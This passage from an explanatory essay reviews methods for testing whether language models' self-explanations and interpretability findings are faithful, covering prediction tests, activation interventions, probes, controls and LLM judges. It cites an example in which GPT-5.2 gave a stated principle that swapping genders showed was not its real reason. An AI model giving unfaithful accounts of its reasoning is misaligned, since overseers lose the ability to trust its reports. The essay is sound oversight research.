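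Even those 4 points could be luck. Suppose there were 100 altered applications, and the explanation corrected six of the reader's predictions and spoiled two. If the explanation had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29 percent of the time. With 1,000 applications, 60 corrected and 20 spoiled, the same gain would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described real people, such as patients who might have heart disease, and the altered version described another person from the same dataset who differed in at most two features. Five other language models served as readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains of 11 to 37 percent. The gain was highest for diabetes diagnosis (42.8 percent on average) and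 lowest for moral dilemmas (6 percent).

A gain of 100 percent was not always possible, because models sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. A reader who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 77.8 percent. The model's explanations achieved 35.6 percent, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

In 5 to 15 percent of cases, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

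Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use both people and AI judges as readers. Mayne and colleagues also describe their results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same before-and-after design to compare free-form explanations with verbal lists of the features that influenced an answer.

An explanation can help a reader without coming from the model it explains. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced larger gains, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. But the replacements still produced 88 to 95 percent of the original gain. The models that wrote them had no access to the original model's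 workings, so the replacements were confabulated accounts of that model. They were often useful anyway, probably because different models give similar answers for similar reasons.

In the loan example, an outside model's explanation might raise the reader's accuracy to 81 percent. Only 1 of the original 4 points would then be evidence of information derived from the bank's model. The other 3 would still help someone who only wants to predict that model's decisions.

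A prediction test can therefore rule out an explanation that is useless or misleading, but it can't by itself show where a useful one came from. Its score is an average, like fidelity, so it can miss rare behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write reasoning from which a simulator can predict their answers to altered questions. This rewards disclosure, which the penalty in Google's run discouraged. But once a model has trained on a test, its score on that test is weaker evidence, so researchers need a different test to check the result.

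### Changing the named cause

An explanation that names a cause implies what should happen if someone changes that cause. Swapping the men and women refuted GPT-5.2's explanation because the stated principle gave gender no role. The same kind of test works on a model's activations.

Observation can't replace intervention. Suppose two activations, a and b, are always equal on natural inputs. Then a model that outputs 2a and one that outputs a + b behave identically on all of those inputs. But raising a by 1 while holding b fixed raises the first model's output by 2 and the second's by 1. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that passive observation can't determine the effect of an intervention that moves activations in a direction in which they don't naturally vary.

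Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, show how hard the results can be to interpret. They studied a model that looks for security flaws in code, and trained a probe to detect whether the model's written reasoning identified a vulnerability. When they removed the probe's direction from the model's activations as it worked, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases. Removing a random direction also changed the verdict in 5 to 11 cases, so the 15 changes alone are not clear evidence that the probe's direction influenced the verdict. It probably mattered more than a random direction, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.051).

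A successful intervention shows that an internal quantity can affect the output, but not that the quantity varied in the original case or that the explanation names it correctly. Interventions may also push a model into states it never reaches by itself. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of the change made by a typical intervention lay outside the variation they had observed among similar prompts, but each group had at most 11 prompts, so almost any change would look unusual.

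A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because disabling one mechanism may change nothing if another is enough to produce the same answer. In a second study, Li, Ma and colleagues looked for the mechanism that made models change factual answers after a hint from a supposed authority. They tried seven kinds of analysis, and none isolated a compact mechanism. They note that one may still exist, and that the result doesn't show the model's written reasoning was unfaithful.

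### Comparisons that remove a source of knowledge

If a method gets the same result without access to what the model learned, the result isn't evidence about what the model learned. Each comparison removes a different source of information.

Running the extraction method on a network with random weights shows how well it scores when there is no learned knowledge to extract. Sparse autoencoders and flexible maps have both scored well on such networks, so a high score from either on a trained network needs to be compared with its score on a random one.

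Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels. Suppose researchers have 500 programs labelled as flawed or sound, and record 4,000 activations for each. With more activations than programs, a linear probe can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training programs is therefore no evidence that the activations encode flaws. On new programs, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance. If it does better, something is wrong with the test. For example, near-copies of the same program may appear in both the training and test sets.

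Comparing a probe with a classifier that sees only the text tests whether the activations add anything. Li, Ma and colleagues trained probes to detect three kinds of step in the security model's reasoning, and the probes achieved AUROC scores of 0.84 to 0.98. But the model was rereading its own reasoning when the activations were recorded, and classifiers that saw only the text did about as well. The probes also had no greater advantage over those classifiers on the model's own reasoning than on analyses by a different model. The high scores showed that the activations contained information about the text the model was reading, which is unsurprising. They did not show that the text described how the model had reached its verdict.

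The same comparison weakened a result in their study of authority hints. An automated monitor that read the model's reasoning correctly identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well. The monitor's success was therefore no evidence that the reasoning had helped.

A probe that only matches a control may still be reading the activations correctly, because the activations and the text may contain the same information. To distinguish this from confabulation, researchers need cases where the activations and the text differ.

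### Repeating the extraction

If an explanation changes whenever someone retrains the extraction tool or draws a new sample, it probably doesn't describe the model. Symbolic regression failed this test when it produced five different laws of gravity for one transformer trained on orbits.

Real findings can also fail to recur when the extraction is repeated. Jedryszek and Crook compared sparse autoencoders trained from three random starting points on the same protein model. They called a feature from the first autoencoder stable if each of the other two contained a feature pointing in a similar enough direction. Of the features that respond to a particular amino acid, 56 percent were stable, but only 15 percent of the features for known functional sites were.

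One unstable feature responded to a sequence of three amino acids (histidine, arginine and aspartate) found in enzymes called kinases. It detected 9 of the 23 examples in the data, and in proteins that contain the sequence, it responded to no other histidine. Four features for zinc-binding sites also matched the biological databases and fell below the stability cutoff. A filter that kept only stable features would have discarded all five, even though scientists would most want specific biological features like these.

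An artefact of a method will appear every time someone repeats that method, so agreement between methods that make different assumptions is better evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one method.

### Known mistakes and planted causes

When a model's answers are right, an explanation of how to do the task can easily pass for an explanation of how the model does it. The model's mistakes are more informative. For example, the schoolbook method of addition always gives the correct sum, so it can't explain why a model gets a particular sum wrong. TREPAN's trees were tested this way, by counting the errors they shared with their networks.

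This test works only if someone knows which answers are mistakes. It also needs a baseline, as fidelity does.

Researchers can test an extraction method on something they planted themselves, so that they know the correct account in advance. In the hint experiments they plant a cause in the question, and in the experiments with secret words they plant a fact in the model. If a method fails on these tests, an ambiguous answer can't explain the failure. Success is harder to generalise from, since planted secrets may be unusually easy to find.

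### Checking the claim against the world

An experiment or proof can show that an extracted claim is true, as a proof did for the theorem about knots, but it can't show that the claim describes the model.

A false claim can also be a faithful report of what went wrong. In one of Li, Ma and colleagues' cases, the security model examined C code, in which a null character marks the end of a piece of text. According to the model's explanation, null characters inside the text would make the program reserve too little memory and so overflow it. This was wrong, because the function that measures the text and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. If the model's verdict did depend on that mistake, the explanation was faithful even though it was wrong about the code, and correcting it would have made it less faithful.

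### Which tests suit which claim

The usefulness of each test depends on whether the claim is about the world or the model:

| Test | Scientific claim | Claim about latent knowledge | When no person can judge the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new answers | Weak, since the model may be wrong | Useful if the hidden fact affects other behaviour | Still works |
| Changing the named cause | Rarely needed | Essential | Still works |
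| Comparing with controls | Shows whether the model was needed | Essential | Works in part |
| Repeating the extraction | Helps choose what to test | Weak | Still works |
| Matching errors | Shared errors count against the claim | Strong | Fails |
| Recovering planted facts | Tests only the method | Tests only the method | Limited to facts people know |
| Checking the world | Decisive | Cannot show what the model represents | Needs an experiment or proof |

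Someone with a scientific claim can put most of their effort into checking it against the world. Comparing it with a simpler analysis is still worthwhile, because this shows whether the next discovery is likely to need the model. For latent knowledge, the most informative combination is to intervene on the model and to have a reader assess the text alone, since these two tests can catch different errors.

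Controls only partly work when nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can still compare a reader of activations with a reader of text, but they can't tell which is right if the two disagree.

Using another AI system as the judge doesn't necessarily help. Li, Ma and colleagues asked a jury of three language models to assess the security model's analyses, and gave it the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury was right 42 percent of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53 percent. Across three security models, it caught only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. It unanimously accepted the argument about null characters, which a human expert rejected. Stronger judges may do better, but this jury failed despite having far more help than anyone would have when judging a superhuman model.

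Interventions do not depend on a judge in the same way. In the vault example, suppose researchers could change the predictor's representation of the diamond's position without changing the video it predicts. A direct translator's answer should change, but a human simulator's should stay the same, because a person watching the video would see no difference. To run this test, researchers would first have to find the part of the predictor that represents the diamond's position. They would also need evidence that it represents the position and not something correlated with it, such as whether the alarm has gone off.
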